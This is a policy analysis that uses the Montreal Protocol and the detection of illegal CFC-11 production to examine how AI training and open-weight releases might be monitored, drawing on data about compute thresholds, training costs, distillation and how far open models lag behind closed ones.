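At first, the committee dealt mostly with missing data. Many countries could not say how much they used because customs codes did not distinguish one chemical from another, and importers often treated their figures as confidential. UNEP had kept national figures secret until the London meeting decided that members' consumption data should be open. Reporting is much better now but still uneven. According to UNEP, exporting countries named the destination for 99% of their reported exports by weight in 2024, while importing countries named the source for only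 72% of their imports. When the source is missing, it is harder to check the importer's figures against the exporter's.

### Barrett's reading of the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, according to NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, and they have ended nearly all production of CFCs. This seems to contradict Barrett's claim that large self-enforcing agreements achieve little. Barrett answers that the rich countries would have acted alone, so the treaty's real task was to stop production from moving elsewhere.

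The American figures support the first part of his answer. Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, cites government estimates that carrying out the Protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion. The benefits, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if everyone took part. These totals depend on forecasts over many decades and on the value placed on each life saved, but even benefits fifty times smaller would exceed the costs. Sunstein accepts that acting alone was worthwhile for some nations, including the United States. Not every industrial country would necessarily have acted alone, however, and Britain and France resisted strong limits for years.

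A country that acted alone would achieve less if its factories moved abroad. The treaty's trade restrictions discouraged such moves because a company that relocated to a non-member country would lose its customers in member countries. The restrictions also gave non-members a reason to join.

Carrying out the threat would have protected members' factories from foreign competition, so members stood to gain from it, unlike the punishers in Barrett's model. The companies' behaviour fits this account. DuPont had already lost business to Europe after the American aerosol ban, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that its support for the Protocol depended on assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage.

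*Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) attributes the Protocol's success to credible sanctions combined with well-designed means of compliance. As with nuclear sanctions, it is hard to measure how much the trade restrictions contributed, because governments seldom have to carry out a threat that works. The fund also arrived at about the same time, and the substitutes were becoming cheaper to adopt. Barrett doubts that strong trade restrictions would be credible or legitimate in a broad climate treaty, and recommends separate agreements for individual gases and industries.

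### The return of CFC-11

By 2010, reported production of CFC-11 was close to zero. The gas still leaked from old refrigerators and insulating foam, so scientists expected emissions to decline slowly as this stock ran down.

In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in the journal *Nature* that emissions had risen instead. They used measurements from remote stations around the world, where the air is well mixed, to estimate the total amount of the gas in the atmosphere. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys roughly 2% of it each year. If *B* is the amount in the atmosphere, Δ*B* is its change over a year and *τ* is the gas's average lifetime of about 50 years, then annual emissions are

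*E* = Δ*B* + *B*/*τ*

The concentration fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. From this, the team calculated that annual emissions had risen by about a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

Changes in the winds that carry the gas to and from the stratosphere could produce a similar slowdown without any new emissions. The team tested this with three-dimensional atmospheric simulations, which suggested that emissions had still risen, though perhaps by only half the first estimate. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which pointed to a source in the north. Old equipment did not seem to explain the rise, so the team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

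The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaigning organisation, looked for the source in China. In July 2018, it reported that 18 of the 21 foam companies it had contacted, spread across ten provinces, had confirmed using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well. The companies described suppliers that made it illegally at hidden sites. These admissions showed that the practice was widespread, but they could not establish how much gas was involved, and most of the companies were users rather than producers.

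Matthew Rigby and colleagues estimated the quantity in 2019, using frequent measurements from stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The concentration at these stations rises briefly when the wind brings polluted air. The team used weather records and models to trace where the air had been, then searched for the pattern of emissions that best matched the peaks. Emissions from eastern China were 7 ± 3 gigagrams a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

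This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global rise. The team found no significant increase in the other regions it could observe, but much of the world is too far from any suitable station. The rest may have come from other parts of China or from other countries, and some of it may reflect errors in the global estimate.

The treaty's members asked their technical panel to investigate, and the panel's task force reported in September 2019 (TEAP, 2019). Meanwhile, Chinese authorities had inspected foam companies and closed illegal plants. The BBC reported that police in Henan province had arrested several suspects with 30 tonnes of CFC-11 in November 2018.

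Emissions fell quickly. Sunyoung Park and colleagues used the regional method again and found that eastern China emitted 5.0 gigagrams in 2019, give or take 1. That was 10 gigagrams less than the annual average for 2014–2017 and slightly below the 7.2 for 2008–2012. In a companion study, Montzka and colleagues found that global emissions fell by 18 gigagrams between 2018 and 2019, to 52. Together, the two declines suggest that a source the East Asian stations could not detect had also shrunk. But they cover different periods and have wide margins of error, so the difference between them is not a reliable estimate of the decline in the rest of the world.

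The crackdown probably caused much of the decline, but the evidence is circumstantial. The 30 tonnes seized in Henan were only about 0.2% of the estimated annual rise in emissions, so the known seizure accounts for almost none of the decline. Park's team also found that emissions of two related chemicals from eastern China had been unexpectedly high after 2013. One was carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Emissions of both fell a year or two before those of CFC-11, so production may have begun to shrink before the scientists published their first findings. Publicity and inspections could then have completed the decline.

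Foam releases its gas over decades, so some of the damage is still to come. Montzka's team estimated that the illegal production added between 90 and 725 gigagrams to the stock that has yet to escape. They expect the effect on the ozone layer to be limited if production does not resume.

### Why hidden factories did not defeat the treaty

Scientists could measure the violation in the atmosphere without finding any of the violators. The total was the same whether three factories had made the gas or three hundred, so the number of producers did not affect detection. The number did matter once police had to find individual plants, and the monitoring stations could narrow the search only to a region. The number of illegal factories is still uncertain. The foam companies' accounts suggest many small suppliers, but a few medium-sized plants could have produced much of the gas.

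Detection was also slow. The rise began around 2013, but nobody reported it for five years. EIA's *F Gases at the Fenceline* (2023) argues that more targeted monitoring could have revealed it earlier, and that governments still track emissions from chemical plants poorly. Legal production can also hide illegal production. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* excludes chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products. According to UNEP, members reported making nearly 654,000 tonnes of supposedly phased-out substances in 2023, 97% of which was CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform.

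The five-year delay in detection was tolerable because CFCs damage the ozone layer gradually. The extra 13 gigagrams of emissions equalled about 4% of the CFC-11 that treaty members consumed in 1986, which was about 354 gigagrams. If the first illegal tonne had been enough to destroy the ozone layer, detecting it five years later would have been useless.

Other governments also had only one state to deal with for the emissions they could trace. China had joined the treaty and accepted money from the fund to close its CFC plants. Its government could inspect factories and arrest people there, which no foreign government could do. If the same quantity had come from small workshops in thirty countries with weak police forces, the measurements would have been just as alarming but much harder to act on.

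Expensive substitutes helped win DuPont's support in 1987 because the company expected to sell them, but they only raised costs for the small foam manufacturers that later violated the treaty. Maxwell and Briscoe had warned in 1997 that small producers, especially in developing countries, would be the treaty's main losers because they could not compete in the new markets. A restriction that benefits the leading companies can therefore give smaller ones a reason to cheat.

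Hidden AI developers would have similar reasons to break a limit that raised their costs, but copying or running a model leaves no trace in the air that a foreign station could measure. Large training runs have physical signs, including their demand for chips and electricity, so the CFC-11 case is a more hopeful precedent for policing training than for policing copies of a released model.

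## What it costs to train advanced AI and how many can pay

Governments can watch every large training run only if there are few such runs. Training a frontier model costs more every year, which keeps most actors out, but more of them can afford to reproduce what the frontier achieved a few years earlier because that cost falls every year.

### Developers by country

The 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI listed in mid-2025 can be sorted by developer.

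| Country | Developers, with number of models | Total models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | OpenAI (8), Google (6), Anthropic (5), Inflection (2), Meta (2), xAI (2), Nvidia (1) | 26 |
| China | Zhipu (2), ByteDance (1), Huawei (1) | 4 |
| France | Mistral (2) | 2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Aramco (1) | 1 |

Three American companies trained 19 of the 33 models. Many of the compute figures are rough because developers often keep them secret, so Epoch AI has to estimate them from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might have passed the threshold.

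Public estimates put only two developers, both American, above 10²⁶ FLOP. xAI (now SpaceXAI) used about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 3 and 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, which was the largest training run known to Epoch AI as of September 2026. Anthropic may have used 1.5 × 10²⁶ to train Claude Opus 4, but that estimate is speculative.

If "near the frontier" means within a factor of ten of Grok 4's training compute, the threshold is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Google, Meta and OpenAI then also qualify, bringing the total to five developers, all in the United States.

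China is closer to the United States in the number of models it produces than in their size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable American models in 2025, 30 Chinese ones and five from South Korea. A model can count as notable for record test results, heavy use, many citations or a high training cost. Alibaba released 11 notable models that year and Anthropic seven, but Alibaba had no model on the mid-2025 list. Chinese developers have far fewer chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

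### The price of a large run

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives enough detail to estimate the hardware a training run needs. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform nearly 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, though developers usually get only 20% to 60% of that in training. At 40%, one chip completes about 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days, a typical length for a frontier run. Each chip costs $24,000 to $48,000, including its share of the servers and networking.

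| Training compute | H100s needed for 100 days | Cost of buying them |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | $70–140 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | $0.7–1.4 billion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4) | 146,000 | $3.5–7 billion |

Developers rent these chips or reuse them for years, so a single run costs much less than the hardware. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. The report cites an Epoch AI projection that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

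Many governments and large companies could pay for one such run. Competing at the frontier costs far more, because developers test many ideas before a final training run. OpenAI probably used most of its 2024 development compute for research and experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of 2025, the five leading developers each used the equivalent of 0.6 to 1.7 million H100s, roughly 20 to 60 times as many as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times its 2025 budget.

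Many chips exist outside those five companies. Stanford HAI estimates the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100 equivalents, enough in principle for nearly 600 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. A government or cloud company that already has some of these chips and can find the engineers could start training advanced AI sooner than one starting from nothing.

### Two forecasts of model numbers

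Two 2025 studies forecast how many models will pass fixed thresholds. The first, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, starts with the total compute available for AI. Kumar and Manning took two figures for its annual growth, 3.4-fold and 6.3-fold, from different sources and gave the lower one three times the weight, which yields about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the following two years.

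The next step divides the training compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, each tenfold size class received roughly ten times as much compute as the class below it, so models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of the total. A simulation then draws models at random from each class until the compute for that class runs out, and repeats this 1,000 times.

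Epoch AI instead started from the largest training run. It projected that run's compute from the yearly growth in hardware investment (about threefold), computing power per dollar (1.3-fold) and the length of the run (about 13%). It then assumed that the number of notable models would grow by 18% a year and that their sizes, relative to the largest, would be distributed much as in the past. Its "conservative" and "aggressive" scenarios vary the investment, the number of models and how many are near the frontier.

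| Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by | Kumar and Manning: median (90% interval) | Epoch AI: median (range of scenarios) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 (3–11) | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 (12–38) | about 30 (10–80) |
| End of 2027 | 47 (27–81) | 80 |
| End of 2028 | 81 (45–148) | |
| End of 2029 | | 235 (61–528) |

These are counts of models, and Epoch AI lists forecasting the number of developers as future work. The mid-2025 list averages 2.75 models per developer. If that ratio held, 81 models would mean about 30 developers, and 235 models would mean about 85. The true numbers could be lower, because the leading companies keep adding models while many others train only one or two.

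### Why the number near the frontier stays flat

Simple arithmetic shows why Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run to stay at 14 to 16 a year. Suppose the largest run takes 16% of the year's training compute, and the average model in the top size class is 40% as large. The class has 90% of the compute to share out, so it has room for

0.9 / (0.16 × 0.4) ≈ 14 models

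This calculation does not depend on the total amount of compute. If that total quadruples, the largest run and the runs closest to it in size all become four times bigger, and the number of these runs stays the same.

The result depends heavily on the share of training compute that the largest run takes. If one developer used half the world's training compute on a single model, the same calculation would give only four or five models near the frontier. Kumar and Manning let this share vary between about 5% and 50%, so their intervals are wide, with a range of seven to 35 models for 2028. Epoch AI assumes the number of models near the frontier instead of deriving it, using 11 a year by 2030 in its median scenario, three in the conservative one and 56 in the aggressive one.

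In the conservative scenario, investment levels off at $30 billion for the largest computing cluster, and only one or two developers keep spending that much. The median scenario has a $200 billion cluster by 2030. Epoch AI first assumed $300 billion but lowered the figure after finding that the world would probably not have enough electricity for all the training runs it implied. Few companies or governments could pay $200 billion for one cluster, so the number of developers at the frontier could fall even as the number training models above 10²⁶ FLOP rises into the dozens.

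### How the forecasts had fared by late 2026

Early data fit the forecast for the lower threshold. Kumar and Manning expected between 32 and 64 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI had already found 33 by the middle of that year. Kumar and Manning's method also reproduced the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this was an easy test because they had built the method using data from those years.

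The forecasts of how many models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP look too high. Frontier training compute had been growing about fivefold a year, which would have led to a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP within a year of Grok 4, but no such run was publicly known by September 2026. In December, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many far less. Some of these had advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. If one of the five leading developers rarely passed the threshold, it seems unlikely that 24 or 30 models would pass it by the end of the year.

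Most of the companies no longer disclose their training compute, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. OpenAI and Google may have passed 10²⁶ FLOP several times without saying so. McCandlish's statement also does not rule out that Anthropic's most powerful models used more.

Several assumptions behind the forecasts have turned out too high. The number of notable models fell slightly in 2025 instead of growing by 18%, although the newest models take time to enter the database. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, less than the 4.1-fold growth that Kumar and Manning assumed for AI use. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also attributes the shortage of giant training runs to the time companies needed to build bigger data centres, and to researchers finding ways to get more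 performance from the same compute. The article predicts that both effects will be temporary.

The second reason is worrying for enforcement. Large runs seem to be scarce partly because powerful models no longer need runs that large, so the shortage doesn't necessarily mean that few actors can build powerful models.

### Limits that stay still while methods improve

Governments have mostly chosen fixed thresholds. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. According to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), McCandlish later clarified that his figure also included these stages of training. If so, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below California's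 threshold.

A threshold that moves with the largest training run could also miss some of the Claude models. For example, a threshold of a tenth of Grok 4's compute would be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and some of the Claude models may have used less than that.

Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute each year, so a fixed compute threshold permits increasingly capable models. Estimates of this algorithmic progress range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At threefold a year, near the middle of the range, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028 would achieve what 9 × 10²⁶ could in 2026. To keep forbidding the same capability, a government would have to lower a threshold of 10²⁶ to 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. The hardware needed to break the limit would shrink from 29,000 H100s to about 3,200.

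Training runs also become easier to hide as they shrink. OpenAI's reported power use implies about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, so 29,000 of them would draw about 32 megawatts. That is about 3% of the power capacity of the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, one of the largest in the world. The 3,200 chips would need only 3.5 megawatts.

backslashN argues that this undermines most proposals for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One of them, called Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. A forum member replying as Vladimir_Nesov was less pessimistic. He pointed out that the strongest models may still need more than 10²⁶ FLOP, in which case inspectors could watch for those runs. Both agree that the date at which unmonitored clusters become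 dangerous depends on how much compute a dangerous capability requires, which nobody has established.

Some developers are looking for a limit that would track capability more closely. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Better algorithms and more compute both reduce loss, so a developer couldn't avoid such a limit by training more efficiently. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on behalf of Anthropic but notes that pre-training loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A developer could stop at the agreed loss and still make the model much better at writing code or solving scientific problems. Outsiders also can't measure a secret model's loss by counting chips or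 monitoring power lines.

### When each actor can afford the same capability

The access effect described by Pilz and colleagues can be put into numbers. If the cost of training to a given capability starts at *C*₀ and falls by a factor of *k* each year, an actor with a budget of *B* can afford it after

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*B*) / ln *k* years

The value of *k* reflects both cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Epoch AI's 1.3-fold annual improvement in hardware and its range for algorithms give a *k* between 2.3 and 6.9, with a middle value of about 4. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. That would be a fall of about 3.2-fold a year, which is within this range.

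In this example, a frontier model costs $1 billion to train in 2027. The invented budgets are $500 million for a state, $100 million for a large firm outside the leading group and $5 million for a small firm.

| Yearly fall in cost | State ($500 million) | Large firm ($100 million) | Small firm ($5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3-fold | 10 months | 2.7 years | 6.2 years |
| 4-fold | 6 months | 1.7 years | 3.8 years |
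| 6.9-fold | 4 months | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |

If the leader finished the model at the start of 2027, then at the middle rate the state could train it in mid-2027, the large firm in autumn 2028 and the small firm in late 2030. An agreement meant to keep this capability from small firms would then have less than four years before they could afford it.

Meanwhile, the performance effect helps the leader. At the middle rate, $1 billion would buy a model a year later that would originally have cost $4 billion. If the leader also tripled its spending, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of the trend, its next model would originally have cost $12 billion. Pilz and colleagues add that leaders tend to make their own efficiency discoveries and keep them private, which widens the gap further.

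The waiting times in the table may be too short for the small firm. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his invented example, a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each input, improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and fourfold at 10²⁵. Researchers who measure progress in large runs would then overestimate the efficiency gains for a firm that can only afford small ones.

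The budgets also cover only the final training run, and a newcomer needs people who know how to carry it out. Newcomers can save money on experiments by copying published methods, but the leading developers now publish little. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models released in 2025.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Latecomers can also save money through distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher. According to CNAS, developers can use the teacher to write practice problems and solutions, or extract its step-by-step reasoning for their own model to imitate. They can also use it to remove errors from their training data and to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. A strong grader is especially useful for tasks such as rewriting a large program, where a weak one cannot tell whether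 the result is right.

Developers routinely distil their own models, and some sell tools that let customers do it. The dispute is about unauthorised distillation. Anthropic accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. One network ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

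Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained between 150 and 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. CNAS compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used for a stage of R1's training in which the model imitates good solutions. It concludes that even a third of the total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". By these figures, a third would be 8 to 21 times as large, which is still a large difference.

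It is unclear how far distillation lowers the entry cost. A proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher's answers, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at full scale. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. Distillation would produce this pattern if practical skills are easier to copy, but Chinese companies may also have just concentrated on the skills that customers pay for. CNAS argues that competitive firms would not put so much effort into distillation if it didn't help them. This is reasonable, though most of the evidence comes from American companies with an interest in stopping their competitors.

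Distillation mainly reduces the need for expert-written data and some of the later training. The student model still requires a strong base model, which someone has to pre-train. An effective limit on frontier training would also mean that latecomers could copy nothing better than existing models.

A developer can refuse to serve suspicious customers, but enforcement is difficult when each company sees only part of the activity. Someone who wants Claude's answers can get them from Anthropic, from a cloud provider or from a reseller. Amazon, for example, promises customers that it won't share their inputs or the model's outputs with the developer. Once one latecomer has trained a model on an American model's answers, others can use that latecomer's model instead of the American one to train their own.

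### AI in place of scarce researchers

Scarce expertise has so far kept out some actors that could afford the chips. AI may remove this barrier, because it now does much of the work of building AI. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. That rate cannot last long, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year. The figure measures how much AI the researchers use, not how much more research they complete.

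Better evidence exists, but most of it is secret. The evaluation group METR spent October 2026 assessing how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with unusually good access to the company. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's assessors found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which suggests it still considers know-how a real obstacle for its competitors.

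Latecomers may get some of that know-how from the models themselves. A firm with ten engineers could rent agents that can already find faults in a training run. MiniMax says its M2.7 was its first model to assist in its own training, so the practice has already spread beyond the American leaders.

The leaders should also gain from this, perhaps more than others, because they have the best models months before anyone else and far more chips to run them on. If AI research becomes mostly a matter of running agents, compute could become a more important entry cost and skilled people a less important one. There might then be fewer developers at the frontier, but any state or firm with enough chips could train a model somewhat behind it.

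### When enforcement falls behind

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, uses an economic framework to describe how falling costs could make enforcement harder. It assumes that each actor weighs the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it, so more actors find the capability worth acquiring as the cost falls. The authorities are willing to let only some of these actors have it and must stop the rest. Their task grows every year, even if their policy and everyone's motives stay the same, and may eventually exceed what they can sustain.

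An example with invented numbers, simpler than Sytsma's framework, shows how this could happen. Ten actors are willing to pay the original price for a capability, and the authorities tolerate all ten. The price then falls by three-quarters each year, and each fall doubles the number of actors willing to pay. After three years there are 80 actors, 70 of them unauthorised. After four years there are 160, 150 of them unauthorised. If the authorities can police 100 unauthorised actors, they lose control during the fourth year.

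Export controls that made the capability four times as expensive would delay this by one year. Doubling the number of actors the authorities could police would delay it by slightly less than a year, because the number of willing buyers doubles every year. Neither measure would change the eventual outcome, which matches Sytsma's view that controls that raise costs may not contain a capability permanently.

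Such controls also deter only the actors for whom the capability is barely worth its price. Raising the cost of a model from $100 million to $400 million will deter a small firm that values it at $150 million, but not a government that would pay $2 billion. The controls may therefore remove many actors while leaving the most determined ones.

Sytsma does not consider failure inevitable, because it requires three conditions to hold at once and policy can influence two of them. The report recommends enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Governments did this for CFCs by regulating a few producers instead of millions of users, and controls on chip suppliers might work similarly for AI. Sytsma would use the time gained to build defences and to secure the things an attacker needs besides a model. Someone whose AI system can design a pathogen still needs laboratory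 materials to make it, and these may stay scarce after the model has become cheap.

The nuclear record suggests that enforcement can work even when costs fall. In Sytsma's terms, centrifuges lowered the cost of acquiring a bomb, but alliances and the threat of sanctions lowered its net value for many governments. Lowering the net value of a powerful AI model would be harder, because a company can sell what the model produces, and each improvement makes having one more attractive.

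## How open weights multiply the actors who can run advanced AI

When a developer publishes a model's weights, actors that could not afford to train the model can run it. One company's decision can spread a capability from a few developers to thousands of strangers in a day, and nobody can reverse this afterward.

### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer that only sells access to a model can cut off customers or withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that publishing the weights permanently removes both options, because people can download copies, pass them on and run them on private systems. Users can also remove a published model's built-in safeguards.

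A government can stop a factory from making CFCs by closing it, but if it closed an AI developer, every copy of the models the developer had published would still work, and anyone with a copy could make another.

Developers can release open weights under a licence that forbids certain uses, but they have little power to enforce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, gives the example of Meta. Its licence prohibited military use, yet its models were allegedly used in Chinese military work.

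People also modify published models after release. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. A safety test before release can therefore measure only the original version, and some derivatives may be more capable in a particular field.

In August 2026, the Chinese developer Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks. It had trained the model to find security flaws and held it back because it found the model so good at exploiting them. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners had access in the meantime, while the company strengthened its controls. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model after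 publication.

### How many months open models are behind

How long open models take to match closed ones matters for enforcement, because until they do, only developers that can train a similar model have the capability. Researchers usually measure this lag by taking the best open model available and finding how long ago the best closed model was about as good. Epoch AI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, use indexes that combine many tests. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses a version of Epoch AI's index for cybersecurity alone. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test the models themselves.

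| Source | Date | Ability | Delay behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | 3 months on average since January 2023 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
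| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |

For the May 2026 figure, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model to date on each day from 1 January to 28 May and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of the recalculations. This is a generous standard. If the open model's main score must be higher, the delay is six months instead of four.

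The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because one average covers almost three years and the other covers five months.

How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the day of measurement. When the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Raschka finds that several major open models were between two and six months behind at launch, including Llama 3.1 405B (71 days) in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 (130 days) in 2025.

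In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a trend line for a popular index of AI performance and projected that the delay would reach zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted this result because the average delay across 18 separate tests had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka published his measurement, which used a related index from the same company and showed open models still three months behind.

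AISI tested cyber skills with 70 short tasks and several simulated networks. One network represents a company, and attacking it takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, published in June 2026, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier, and on the company network it did about as well as a model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in cyber skills seems to have narrowed.

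Epoch AI's longer estimate for October does not necessarily mean that the gap between open and closed models widened again. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the cyber index, between closed models from March (157) and April (162 and 165). They made the comparison about two months after Z.ai announced the model. Measured from the announcement, the delay would be four or five months, within AISI's range. Lyptus Research estimated the delay at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

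### Why the true delay is probably longer

Epoch AI gives two reasons to think its figures understate the delay. Developers can practise for public tests but not for private ones, whose questions are secret. Open models tend to do worse than closed models on the private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. An open model that matches a closed one on a public test may therefore be less useful for work that no test anticipated.

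The other reason is that companies do not always release their best models. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and starts selling it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The measured delay is four months, but the company had the capability seven months before it became openly available. The unmeasured period before release could be longer for a model the company considers dangerous.

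A hard test can also show a gap between models that their average scores obscure. In July 2026, the American and British institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never achieved the most severe outcome, which is running any code the attacker chooses. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards turned off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

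But such a large gap can close quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 a few weeks later, and in Z.ai's own tests only two closed models did better on the same tasks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could about five months earlier. Z.ai therefore caught up slightly faster than Anthropic had expected.

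AISI notes that it did not tune its methods to get the best from open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly and made the delay look longer than it is. Attackers with a strong interest in one task may do that tuning.

A model can also be dangerous while it is months behind. CNAS (2026) argues that governments should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, as well as by how far they trail American ones. For example, Firefox's developers publish the code that repairs a security flaw before the update reaches users, so anyone who can work out the flaw from the repair has a short time to exploit it. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 did this for six versions of Firefox at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Closed models were well ahead of GLM-5.3 by then, but their lead would not protect any of Firefox's more than 200 million users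 whose browsers had not yet updated.

A limit on release could therefore have the same weakness as the moving limits on training compute described earlier. If developers may publish any model that is six months behind the frontier, every capability still becomes public, only six months later. To keep a particular capability from becoming public, the limit has to cover it specifically and stay in force after the frontier advances.

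### Few publishers and many users

Only a few developers publish the weights of models close to the frontier. The main ones in late 2026 are Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States. Other companies, including Google and OpenAI, have published the weights of smaller models. An agreement not to publish the weights of models above a certain capability level would need to bind only these developers and any others able to train such a model.

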